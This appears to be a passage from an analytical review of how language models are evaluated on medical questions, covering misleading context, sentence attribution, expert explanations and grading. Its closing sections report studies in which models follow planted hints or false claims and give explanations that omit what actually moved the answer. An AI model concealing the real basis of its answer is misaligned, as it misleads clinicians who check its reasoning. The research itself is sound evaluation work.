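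| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3 8B (medical) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

Swapping the order of two documents changed GPT-4o's score by 13 points, though the order should be irrelevant. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the correct document than with none, perhaps because the documents average more than 2,000 words and the model failed to keep track of the content.

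On standard benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B and Meditron3 8B, a medical model built from it, look nearly equal. Meditron3 leads by 2.8 points on MedQA, 0.8 on MedMCQA and 2.6 on PubMedQA. When the models are given an incorrect document, it leads by 23 points.

The scores with incorrect documents are hard to interpret because the prompt told the models to answer from the given context, so a model that repeated a wrong document was following instructions. The answer keys are also sometimes debatable. The key for coffee and weight loss is "yes", based on an analysis that found caffeine "might promote" weight reduction, but a careful doctor could well say no. Because 73.5% of the keyed answers are "no", a program that always answered "no" would have beaten half of the scores in the last three columns.

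In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added false claims to exam questions, including some from MedQA and MedMCQA. Each claim is one sentence that supports a particular wrong option, for example by inventing a threshold or an exception to a rule. Average accuracy across 11 model set-ups fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the models abandoned 51.5% of the answers they had originally got right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best original score, fell from 83.5% to 29.9% and abandoned 65.0% of its correct answers, while GPT-5.4, which started at 81.3%, abandoned 36.1%.

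The main doubt about these figures is whether the original answer was still right after the edit. A panel of clinicians, students and researchers reviewed 89 questions and judged that it was still right in only 84.3% of them. In the worst case, the original answer was wrong for 15.7% of all the questions and the models changed their answers on every one of those. Even then, they would have abandoned (51.5 − 15.7) ÷ 84.3 = 42% of their correct answers on the remaining questions. Answers made wrong by the edits can therefore explain some of the effect but not most of it.

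The models abandoned 69.5% of correct answers when the claim seemed to come from a guideline or other authority, 65.2% when it had no source and 18.5% when it came from the patient. Trusting a guideline over a patient's theory is reasonable, and the statements in an exam question are normally true. A student who read that a new guideline had changed a threshold would probably use the new one. A high rate of abandoned answers therefore partly reflects the habit of accepting what a question states, which exams reward.

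*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared the false clinical claims with a bare statement that a certain wrong option was correct, using 8,627 of the MedMisBench questions. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after a false claim and 49% of the time after the bare statement, and the two open models tested showed the same pattern. The bare statement has no medical content, so it can't change what is wrong with the patient. GPT-5.4 mostly ignored such statements when they came from the patient, so it may have treated the others as something like a leaked answer key.

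### Letting the model check or ask

Most of these tests only let a model answer, whereas a doctor who finds a strange threshold in the notes can look it up or ring the person who wrote it. When Zhou and colleagues gave models a search tool on the hardest of their questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 16.1% of its correct answers, compared with 81.5% without the tool. A smaller Gemini model still abandoned 40.7% with it. Warning models that the added text might be false helped much less, by 10 to 14 points on a mixed sample of questions. Much of what is scored as poor judgement in the strongest models may therefore come from having no way to check the text.

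A model could also question the patient, but that has its own risks. Xia cites a 2026 study of a conversational system whose advice did change with the patient's way of speaking. Xia suggests that the patient's style affected what the system asked next, and so which facts it learned. In Xia's own test, every model received all the facts at once, so a good result there is weak evidence of how well a model would do if it had to gather them.

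A fixed answer key gives no credit for asking a question, even when that is the best reply. A doctor given the MedQA question with the missing ECG would ask to see the tracing, but a model that did the same would score zero.

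## Do models and medical trainees rely on the same sentences?

Editing one detail of a case shows whether an answer responds to that detail, but not which other sentences the model used or whether a doctor would have used the same ones. Hao and colleagues studied this with MedPAIR, which compares relevance labels from medical trainees with estimates of what four models relied on. The models' agreement with the trainees ranged from 44.9% to 65.9%. The disagreement is probably real, but the larger claim, that models answer better without the sentences trainees think unimportant, rests on a weak comparison.

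### How the trainees labelled the cases

The 36 trainees were students at US medical schools, and 72.2% had passed the first part of the licensing exam. For each question, they chose an answer and then labelled every sentence of the case as high relevance, low relevance or irrelevant. Under the instructions, most evidence against a diagnosis counted as low relevance.

Of the four standard benchmarks, only MMLU contributes questions. They come from its professional medicine subset. The paper calls this subset "precision medicine", but the count of 272 questions matches professional medicine. The rest come from the *JAMA* Clinical Challenge (difficult real cases), the exam-preparation site MedBullets, and MedXpertQA, a set of hard specialist questions.

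| Question set | Questions in the full set | Questions with labels | Trainees' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU professional medicine | 272 | 193 | 84.2% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 1,034 | 582 | 55.2% |
| MedBullets | 298 | 207 | 65.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 318 | 23.5% |

Only 2,918 of the trainees' 6,224 answers were correct, about 47%. Hao and colleagues discarded the labels that came with wrong answers, because someone who has misread a case is a poor guide to what matters in it. That left 1,300 questions, each with labels from one to three trainees.

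The team combined the trainees' labels by scoring high relevance as 1, low as 0.5 and irrelevant as 0, then averaging the scores. A sentence averaging above 0.66 counted as highly relevant and one below 0.33 as irrelevant. This method can overrule the majority, although the team describes it as a majority vote. One "high" and two "lows" average 0.67, so the sentence counts as highly relevant even though two of the three trainees rated its relevance low. The published rules also conflict in one case. A "low" and an "irrelevant" average 0.25, which should make the sentence irrelevant, but the team's table of combinations lists it as low relevance.

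Some labels therefore reflect the opinion of a single student. Of the 29 trainees who answered a survey afterwards, 58.6% called the labelling moderately ambiguous. Hao and colleagues describe the labels as approximations based on consensus, not as ground truth.

### How ContextCite estimates what a model used

The easiest way to find out which sentences a model used is to ask it. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, giving it the same instructions as the trainees. But a model's account of which sentences it used may be wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B dismissed the sentence about the parrot but still used it.

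For Qwen-14B, Qwen-72B and Llama-70B, whose makers let anyone download and run them, the team used a method that ignores what the model says about itself. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced the problem as context attribution: estimating how much each part of the input contributed to a particular answer. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers the question with the full case. ContextCite holds that answer fixed, whether it is right or wrong.
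2. ContextCite deletes a random set of sentences. Every possible set is equally likely, so on average half the sentences go.
3. It reads off the probability, *p*, that the model now gives to the original answer, and converts it to log odds, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, and log odds have no such limits, which makes them easier to fit with a straight-line formula.
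4. It repeats this with other random sets. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, 32 deletions were enough to beat the alternatives.
5. It fits one weight per sentence, so that the weights of the sentences left in add up to roughly the right log odds:

log odds ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is still in the case and 0 if it has been removed, *b* is a constant, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure penalises nonzero weights, so most sentences score zero. This suits the many answers that depend on only a few sentences.

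Take the MedQA patient with painful urination, reduced to three sentences: his unprotected sex on a trip, his negative urine culture and his mother's arthritis. Suppose ContextCite finds *b* = −1 and weights of 2, 1.5 and 0. The formula then predicts how likely the model is to keep its answer, chlamydia:

| Deleted | Log odds | Probability of "chlamydia" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 92% |
| The arthritis | 2.5 | 92% |
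| The negative culture | 1.0 | 73% |
| The trip | 0.5 | 62% |
| The trip and the culture | −1.0 | 27% |

This model would be relying on the trip and the culture, as a doctor should. If it had put the weight of 2 on the arthritis instead, its answer would still be correct and its accuracy the same.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that *caused* an answer from sentences that *support* it. ContextCite identifies causes, so it can identify a finding that the model misread. When they planted hidden instructions in a text, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. But their tests used encyclopedia articles and news stories, and they scored whole written statements, whereas an answer in MedPAIR is a single letter.

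### How often did models and trainees agree?

| Model | Method | Agreement with trainees | Accuracy on MMLU professional medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | ContextCite | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen-14B | ContextCite | 56.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | Asking the model | 47.7% | 95.6% |
| Qwen-72B | ContextCite | 44.9% | 89.3% |

The two most accurate models agreed least with the trainees. Four models measured with two different methods can't establish a trend, but Llama-70B and Qwen-72B can be compared fairly because both were measured with ContextCite. Qwen-72B was more accurate on all four question sets, yet its agreement with the trainees was 21 points lower. So a more accurate model doesn't necessarily agree more with trainees.

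These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how much agreement would arise by chance. If the trainees mark 60% of sentences as relevant and a model marks 60% at random, they would agree on about 52% of sentences (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). With three equally common labels, chance agreement would be 33%. Hao and colleagues' project page describes reducing the trainees' labels to two categories, in which case 44.9% might be no better than chance.

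MedPAIR doesn't include how often trainees agreed with each other, and people may well disagree a lot. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities* (2026) offers a rough comparison from a different task. Eight physicians judged whether each choice in 50 clinical cases promoted a given value, violated it or was neutral. Pairs of physicians agreed 59.0% of the time, although all eight had helped to write or approve the cases. Most of their disagreements (83%) were about whether a value was involved at all, which resembles the question of whether a sentence matters. If two trainees agree only about 60% of the time, Llama-70B's 65.9% would be as good as anyone could expect.

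Hao and colleagues print one example question in full, about a 29-year-old woman who has had low back pain for five days. All ten answer options are ways the sacrum (the bone at the base of the spine) can be tilted or twisted, and the correct one is "right-on-right sacral torsion".

| Sentence | Trainees | GPT-4o, asked | Llama-70B, ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is 29 and has had low back pain for five days | High | High | High |
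| Her new job involves walking several miles a day | Low | Low | High |
| The pain doesn't spread, and she has had no injury | Low | High | High |
| She takes only oral contraceptives | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Low |

The team suggests that Llama-70B gave too much weight to the walking, and that both models gave weight to the localised pain because it sounds mechanical. Another possible explanation is that the instructions told trainees to give low relevance to findings that only exclude other conditions, such as the absence of spreading pain and of injury. GPT-4o had the same instructions but applied them less strictly.

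A bigger flaw in the example is that its four sentences don't mention the left or right side of her body or any examination of her back, so a reader can't use them to tell right-on-right torsion from left-on-left. Anyone who chose the keyed option from this text was guessing between the two or remembering the question. The labels show which sentences are about the problem, but a reader can't determine the answer from those sentences.

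### What can a low ContextCite score mean?

A sentence may get a low score because the model did not use it or because other sentences would have led to the same answer. Exam cases contain a lot of this repetition.

In the Guillain-Barré case, suppose that either the missing reflexes or the recent infection is enough for the model. Its log odds stay at 3 as long as one of the two remains and fall to −1 when both are gone. Deleting one sentence at a time would show no effect for either. ContextCite does better, because it sometimes deletes both, but it still gives each a weight of only 2, half the real drop of 4. In general, if any one of *k* findings is enough, each gets

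weight = (drop when all are gone) ÷ 2^(*k* − 1)

because losing one matters only when the random deletion has also taken all the others. With five such findings, each weight is 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25, and the penalty in the last step may well push it to zero. A model that understood all five findings could look as though it had used none of them.

ContextCite's average score fell from about 0.33 at the start of a case to 0.22 a tenth of the way through, then stayed between 0.20 and 0.25. The trainees' labels varied much more with position. Hao and colleagues conclude that ContextCite misses finer judgements of relevance, but repeated evidence spread through a case would also flatten the scores and may explain the pattern.

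Memory causes a similar problem, because deleting a sentence has little effect if the model already knows what the sentence reports, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They used ContextCite to rank passages for models before and after training on a set of documents. The match between the two rankings was 0.42 for Llama 3 8B and 0.39 for Qwen3 8B, where 1 means the same ranking. The scores changed with what the model knew, even though the passages supported the answers as well as before.

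Answering from memory should be less of a problem for cases than for textbook passages, because a patient's culture result is not general knowledge. But a model that saw the question in training could give the answer whichever sentences are deleted, and low scores across the whole case probably don't reveal this reliably. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced facts in source passages with false ones and asked each question again. A model that repeated the original fact must have been using memory, which happened for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be tested. The paper then tested how well attribution scores identified those answers. Deleting one passage at a time gave an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667, and ContextCite gave 0.507, where 0.5 is chance.

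Abbas and colleagues tested fairly small open models on factual questions, mostly about dates, so the exact figures may not apply to medicine. Their result still suggests that ContextCite scores may not show how a model reached its answer.

### The spurious rate

Comparing labels doesn't show whether a model's correct answers depended on the sentences that trainees discounted. To test that, Hao and colleagues removed every sentence the trainees had labelled low or irrelevant and asked the models the questions again. They called the share of answers that changed from right to wrong the spurious rate.

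Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right with the full cases. With the shortened cases, 8 of those 80 become wrong and 6 of the other 20 become right. Accuracy barely moves, from 80% to 78%, though 14 answers have changed from right to wrong or back. As a share of correct answers, the spurious rate is

spurious rate = (right, then wrong) ÷ (right with the full case) = 8 ÷ 80 = 10%

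The published rates run from 1.6% to 18.5%.

| Question set | GPT-4o | Llama-70B | Qwen-72B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| JAMA | 6.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 13.9% |
| MedBullets | 4.8% | 7.7% | 5.8% | 18.5% |
| MedXpertQA | 4.1% | 6.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |

These figures appear to be shares of all questions (8 ÷ 100 = 8% in the example), not of correct answers. For instance, GPT-4o's 2.1% on MMLU is 4 of the 193 questions, and nearly all the other entries also match a whole number of questions out of the full set.

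The choice of denominator matters most when a model gets few questions right. Qwen-14B's 8.8% on MedXpertQA is 28 of 318 questions. It got 67 right with the shortened cases, so it got at most 67 + 28 = 95 right with the full ones. At least 28 ÷ 95 = 29% of its correct answers therefore became wrong when the low-rated sentences were removed, more than three times the published 8.8%.

Some of those answers may not deserve the name "spurious." In the MedQA case of painful urination, the recent onset would count as low relevance, even though it is a clue against tuberculosis. If a model switched its answer to tuberculosis when that detail was removed, the switch would raise the spurious rate, although the model had been right to use the detail.

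Some answers would also change even if nothing were deleted. In Xia's study, some of Gemini 4 Carbon's diagnoses varied between identical runs. Asking each model the unaltered question twice would show how much of the spurious rate is ordinary variation. For a model as unsteady as Qwen-14B, this variation could account for a large part of the rate.

### Did removing sentences make GPT-4o more accurate?

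Hao and colleagues report that it did, on every question set. They also tried other ways of choosing which sentences to keep. The table shows the change in GPT-4o's accuracy, in percentage points, for each.

| Who chose the sentences to keep | MMLU | JAMA | MedBullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | +0.8 | +10.2 | +9.6 | +24.8 |
| GPT-4o, when asked | +1.8 | +10.4 | +8.6 | +8.8 |
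| Qwen-72B, by ContextCite | −1.8 | +4.0 | +2.3 | +24.6 |
| Llama-70B, by ContextCite | −2.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +22.4 |

The article's text doesn't match this table. Hao and colleagues write that GPT-4o's own labels were the least reliable and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the table, GPT-4o's labels never lowered accuracy, and on three of the four sets they came within about a point of the trainees' labels. Only ContextCite lowered accuracy. GPT-4o's labels were clearly the worst only on MedXpertQA.

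More seriously, the "before" and "after" scores seem to come from different sets of questions. GPT-4o's original 95.6% on MMLU can't be a score on the 193 labelled questions, because 184 correct answers would give 95.3% and 185 would give 95.9%. It matches 260 correct out of the full 272. The score after filtering, 96.4%, matches 186 out of 193. The JAMA and MedBullets figures show the same mismatch.

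Hao and colleagues report that GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 39.3% to 73.0%, but this comparison is misleading because the two figures weight the four question sets differently. The 39.3% matches an average weighted by the sizes of the full sets, in which the very hard MedXpertQA makes up 60% of the questions. The 73.0% uses the labelled questions, of which MedXpertQA makes up only 24%. If both figures are weighted by the labelled questions, accuracy starts at 60.7% and the gain shrinks from 34 points to 12.

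Even those 12 points are uncertain. A question has labels only if at least one trainee answered it correctly, so the labelled questions are probably easier than the rest for models too. GPT-4o might have scored well above 16.4% on the 318 labelled MedXpertQA questions with the full text. Three quite different ways of choosing sentences all produced gains of 22 to 25 points on that set, which suggests that the gains may come more from the change in questions than from the change in text.

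The trainees' improvement has the same weakness. They scored 23.5% on MedXpertQA in the first round and 59.5% with shortened cases in the second, but the second round used 93 questions sampled from those that at least one trainee had already answered correctly.

Hao and colleagues also cite standard deviations, nearly all below 0.5, as a sign that the benefits were consistent. For answers scored as right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the accuracy, so it can never exceed 0.5. GPT-4o's 74.5% accuracy on MedBullets gives √(0.745 × 0.255) = 0.44, the value in their table. The standard deviations therefore depend only on accuracy and are not evidence that the benefits were consistent.

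### Do the shortened cases give the answer away?

Even a fair comparison on the same questions would not show why filtering helps. The labels came only from trainees who had already chosen the answer marked correct, so the sentences they kept are, in effect, the evidence for that answer. Hao and colleagues suggest that filtering helps by removing distractions, but it could also help by favouring the right answer.

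The instructions made this worse because trainees were told to give low relevance to history that contradicts the diagnosis and to criteria that could rule it out. The filter then deleted those sentences. For example, a question might test whether a model can weigh four findings that suggest one disease against two that suggest another. The shortened case would keep only the four, so a model could answer correctly without doing the hardest part of the work.

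Comparing the filtered versions with each other avoids the mismatch in questions, if they all cover roughly the same ones. The trainees' choice of sentences beat ContextCite's by 6 to 10 points on JAMA and MedBullets, but by only 0.2 to 2.4 points on MedXpertQA. The trainees' advantage may come from better medical judgement or from knowing the answer, and MedPAIR can't separate the two. Labels from trainees who had answered wrongly would help to separate them, because those labels would also reflect medical training but point towards other options.

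The study also has no condition that deletes the same number of sentences at random. Without one, it's hard to tell whether the choice of sentences mattered or whether shorter cases are easier. Random deletion would also give a baseline for the spurious rate. If removing four random sentences overturned 5% of answers, a rate of 6% for the low-rated sentences would mean little.

Hao and colleagues have since put a better analysis on the project page. It pools 933 questions, gives every condition the same denominator and counts an unanswered question as wrong. It also uses McNemar's test, which looks only at the answers that changed. If *g* answers went from wrong to right and *l* from right to wrong, the test statistic is

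χ² = (*g* − *l*)² ÷ (*g* + *l*)

With 30 gains and 13 losses, the test statistic would be 17² ÷ 43 = 6.7. If filtering made no difference, a value at least this large would have a probability of about 0.01. That would normally count as significant, but it would not be starred on the project page, where the threshold is 0.01 ÷ 7, or about 0.0014, to allow for the number of comparisons.

This analysis is a clear improvement, though two doubts remain. The figures highlight the best-performing set of labels for each model, which tends to overstate the gain because the best of several results is usually partly due to luck. There is also still no condition that deletes sentences at random, since every condition keeps sentences that some labeller picked out.

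### Must a model use the sentences a person would?

It is better for models to rely on the sentences clinicians use, because a doctor checking a model's answer needs to see that it rests on findings a doctor would accept. A sentence that no clinician would use, such as the one about the parrot, is also likely to be a shortcut that fails when the next patient's details are different.

But the MedPAIR results suggest that a model can choose different sentences from the trainees and still do well. GPT-4o's labels matched the trainees' only 47.7% of the time, yet filtering by either set of labels produced almost the same accuracy on three of the four question sets. Llama-70B's scores matched the trainees' best, and filtering by them helped GPT-4o least. So the cases probably contain more than one sound route to the right answer. For example, one doctor can diagnose Guillain-Barré syndrome from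 the missing reflexes and another by excluding the alternatives.

The trainees' ratings were not always a good guide either. The words most typical of their low-rated sentences include "smoke" for MMLU and "travel" for JAMA. A patient's smoking or travel is usually background, but it determines the answer in the MedQA questions about the 67-year-old smoker and the man with painful urination. A model that pays more attention to such details than a student does isn't necessarily making a mistake. One board-certified physician reviewed the trainees' labels, but checked only 30 questions in detail, which is too few to tell how often the trainees had given important information a low rating.

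There is also some evidence that models rely on sensible sentences when nobody has planted a misleading one. Hong and colleagues tested four small open models and identified the sentence in each ordinary MedQA question that most affected the answer. That sentence fitted the rest of the case worst in only 12% to 13% of questions, slightly less than the 15% expected by chance. The researchers judged fit using the models' internal numbers, so this doesn't prove that a doctor would have picked the same sentence. It does count against the idea that these models usually get their answers from oddities in the text.

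MedPAIR tested four models that are now old, and its project page lists no newer ones. Research on newer models suggests that they still rely on some parts of a case more than others. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models, including versions of Claude and GPT, on triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) as they read more of each case. Removing the chief complaint, the main reason the patient came, changed how closely the models' ratings matched the reference ratings, and the change persisted as they read on. When the complaint was delayed instead of removed, agreement returned to normal once it appeared. Removing any of three later parts of the case made almost no difference.

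More information didn't help much either. In one set of cases, Claude's agreement with the reference ratings was 0.39 at the first stage and 0.35 once it had the whole case, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the decline may not be real, but a reader who combined the evidence should have improved.

Trainees would probably also have called the complaint the most relevant part, since they rated the opening sentences of the MedPAIR cases highest. A model that read little beyond the complaint could therefore score well on agreement with trainees. Its failure would show up only in cases where a later finding should have changed the rating. However, if removing one later stretch has little effect, the others may have repeated the same information, as in the Guillain-Barré case.

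It would be fairer to compare a model with the range of sentences that competent doctors use than with the choices of one set of trainees. Several doctors would independently label the sentences they used in each case, and researchers would measure how often the doctors agreed with each other before comparing a model with them. A model that disagreed with the doctors no more than they disagreed among themselves would be within the normal range. If only the model relied on a sentence, a specialist would judge whether changing that detail should change the answer. If it should, the model may have used a relevant detail that the doctors missed.

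## Would written explanations show how a model used the case?

Written explanations would show this only partly, and how much they show depends on who wrote them. Researchers can check whether a model gives good reasons by comparing its explanation with the expert explanation stored with the question. A model's own explanation is supposed to describe how it reached its answer, but it can be wrong about this. For example, a model that remembered the Guillain-Barré question from its training data could still write a flawless paragraph about missing reflexes.

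### Datasets with experts' explanations

Most of MedMCQA's explanations cover the subject in general and don't discuss the patient. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected more useful ones in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, for 1,524 difficult real cases from the *JAMA* Clinical Challenge and 308 practice questions from MedBullets. Experts wrote these explanations, which average 632 tokens for the *JAMA* cases and 413 for the MedBullets questions and usually cover why the other options are wrong.

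The team gave seven models each question together with its correct answer and asked them to explain why it was best. This tests whether a model can justify an answer, but doesn't show how it would have found one. People with advanced degrees in medicine or health care then rated the explanations for 30 MedBullets questions, apparently out of 5. GPT-4 averaged 4.45 for correctness but only 3.35 for completeness, which required convincing reasons for accepting or rejecting every option. Google's PaLM 2 averaged 4.35 and 2.67. The explanations were mostly correct, but they often left out part of the argument.

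*DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) ties its explanations to particular passages of the patient's record, so they are the closest of these to relevance labels. Nine physicians annotated 511 hospital notes, and three senior experts checked the work. In each note, the physician highlighted the passages that supported the diagnosis (8.5 on average), wrote why each one mattered, and linked it to a step in the diagnosis, such as "suspected stroke" or "haemorrhagic stroke". The steps follow published guidelines.

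A model receives the note and a diagram of the diagnostic steps, and has to produce the same kind of annotation. Two of the scores are

observation score = passages both chose ÷ passages either chose

explanation score = passages with a matching reason and step ÷ passages either chose

Suppose a physician highlights 8 passages and a model highlights 10, with 6 in common. Together they chose 12 different passages, so the observation score is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. If the model's reason and step match the physician's for 3 of the 6 shared passages, the explanation score is 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25.

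| Model | Correct diagnoses | Observation score | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.0% | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.6% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5% | 0.28 | 0.10 |

GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were equally good at naming the disease, but GPT-4 Turbo's reasons matched the physicians' much more often, a difference that accuracy alone would not show. The annotations also help locate mistakes. In a note about a stroke caused by bleeding, GPT-4 Turbo treated a brief loss of vision as proof of a stroke caused by a clot and gave little weight to the blood found in the patient's brain.

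A low explanation score doesn't always mean bad reasoning, because a model loses credit for any passage the physician didn't highlight, even a relevant one. Wang and colleagues confusingly call this measure "faithfulness", but it measures agreement with physicians, and a model could agree with them completely while having reached its diagnosis some other way.

One side experiment is better evidence that models used the notes. In 73 cases, the note had too little evidence for the recorded diagnosis, so physicians added a plausible finding. GPT-4 Turbo diagnosed 33% of these cases correctly from the original notes and 55% with the added finding.

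Newer datasets divide the expert's reasoning into steps. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced MedThink-Bench, whose 500 questions come with step-by-step rationales by medical experts. The score is the share of the expert's steps that appear in the model's text, so a model that picks the right option but skips half the steps scores 50%. MedR-Bench takes its reference reasoning for 1,453 cases from published case reports. According to *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), the models' steps on MedR-Bench were mostly accurate, but critical ones were sometimes missing.

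### Who grades the explanations?

A simple program can check a letter against a key, but a person or another model has to read an explanation to judge it. The easiest alternative is to measure how similar the model's text is to an expert's. ROUGE-L, for example, uses the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The sentences "Absent reflexes suggest Guillain-Barré syndrome" and "Normal reflexes suggest Guillain-Barré syndrome" would score as nearly identical, though the second is wrong.

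Chen and colleagues compared eleven automatic scores with the human ratings of GPT-4's explanations. ROUGE-L had a correlation of −0.28 with completeness and −0.01 with correctness. The highest of all 33 correlations was 0.32, below the roughly 0.36 needed to distinguish a correlation from chance with only 30 explanations. MedAlpaca, a small medical model, ranked first on a score meant to measure consistency with the question because its "explanations" contained text copied from the question.

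Another language model works better as the judge, but researchers need to check it against physicians. Wang and colleagues checked their judge, Llama 3 8B, on 100 notes against the majority decision of three physicians. It agreed with them on 89% of the passages and 84% of the reasons. The published margins of error don't contain these averages (the one for 89% runs from 84% to 88%), so some of the figures must be wrong, though probably not by much.

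Percentages like these also include agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the physicians and the judge each accept 80% of the reasons, they would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is only moderate. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judge models in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa.

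Human graders don't always agree either. When doctors used a tool called IDEA to score the reasoning in clinical notes, their agreement was between 0.53 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A revised version with clearer criteria reached 0.84. Jiang and colleagues report that model judges also agreed with each other much more when they answered a list of yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall mark. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in health care, adds that prompting a judge to reason step by step can affect its agreement with clinicians.

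### Grading open answers with HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies the checklist idea to conversations about health and gives the model no answer options. Most of its 5,000 conversations are synthetic, and each ends with a message the model must answer. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. They wrote 48,562 checklist criteria. According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, and a grader based on GPT-4.1 decides which ones a reply meets.

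Suppose a user writes that it has hurt to urinate for three days and asks what to take. A made-up checklist gives 8 points for asking about new sexual partners, 7 for advising a urine test and 5 for explaining when to get urgent help. It subtracts 6 for suggesting leftover antibiotics. A reply that advises the test, explains when to get urgent help and suggests the antibiotics earns 7 + 5 − 6 = 6 out of a possible 20 points, or 0.3.

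One of HealthBench's seven themes is context-seeking, which Warner and colleagues describe as noticing that key information is missing and asking for it. The four standard benchmarks can't reward this. Asking to see the ECG missing from the faulty MedQA question is the kind of reply that could earn points on HealthBench.

Scores on HealthBench also vary much more between models. In OpenAI's published results for its own models, GPT-4o scored 32.0%, o1 41.8% and o3 59.8%, although o1 is first on Vals AI's MedQA leaderboard. The scores depend heavily on which criteria and examples are included. On the subset that uses 34 criteria validated by several physicians, GPT-4o scored 88.7% and o3 92.8%. On the 1,000 hardest examples, GPT-4o scored 0% and o3 31.6%.

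An unweighted checklist can also hide dangerous omissions, because a model can score well if most items are easy, even when it misses a critical warning. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential to safety.

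Even a perfect checklist grades only what the model wrote. A reply that mentions the negative urine culture gets the point whether that result determined the model's answer or the model added it afterwards.

### Does the explanation name what moved the answer?

An explanation is faithful if the reasons in it are the ones that produced the answer. Researchers can't observe those reasons directly, so they create situations in which they know what moved the answer:

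1. They ask a question and record the model's answer.
2. They plant a hint or remove a finding, then ask again.
3. If the answer changes by more than it would between identical runs, the edit caused it.
4. They check whether the explanation mentions the hint or the finding.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", to 100 MedQA questions.

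| Model | Chose the hinted wrong option | Fall in accuracy, in points | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost none |

A model may reasonably follow a user's hint, but its explanation is misleading if it gives medical reasons for the answer and leaves out the hint. A program searched the explanations for mentions of the hint. It could have missed subtle ones, though it agreed with people on the sample they checked.

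Many models also write out their reasoning before they reply, and this reasoning trace reveals more than the reply. When Linzmayer and Elhadad planted false clinical claims or bare statements in favour of a wrong option, they checked both texts for any mention of them. Across three models, 81% to 98% of the traces mentioned the planted sentence, compared with 7% to 90% of the replies. The 7% figure was for bare statements. When a reply didn't mention the bare statement, the model had chosen the wrong option 61% to 88% of the time.

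A planted sentence can also influence a trace that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from a small DeepSeek model, pasted the beginning of each one after the same question without the planted sentence, and let the model finish. When the planted sentence had been a false claim, the model typically chose the wrong option half the time once the pasted part reached about a third of the trace. When it had been a bare statement, the pasted part had to reach about 70%. The false claims had apparently shaped the reasoning from early on, although a reader would have seen no sign of them in the trace.

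Companies often withhold the full trace, which makes outside checking much harder. In the same study, another model caught 78% of the corrupted answers at a 5% false-alarm rate when it read an open trace with guidance on what to look for. When it read only the replies, it caught at most 32%.

### Removing findings that the case really contains

Hints show that an explanation can be incomplete, but patients don't arrive with hints. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested the findings in 30 MedQA patient cases. GPT-4o rewrote each case several times, leaving out a different piece of information each time, and three models answered every version 50 times. The effect of a finding is how much the spread of answers changes without it:

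effect = sum over the options of *q* × ln(*q* ÷ *p*)

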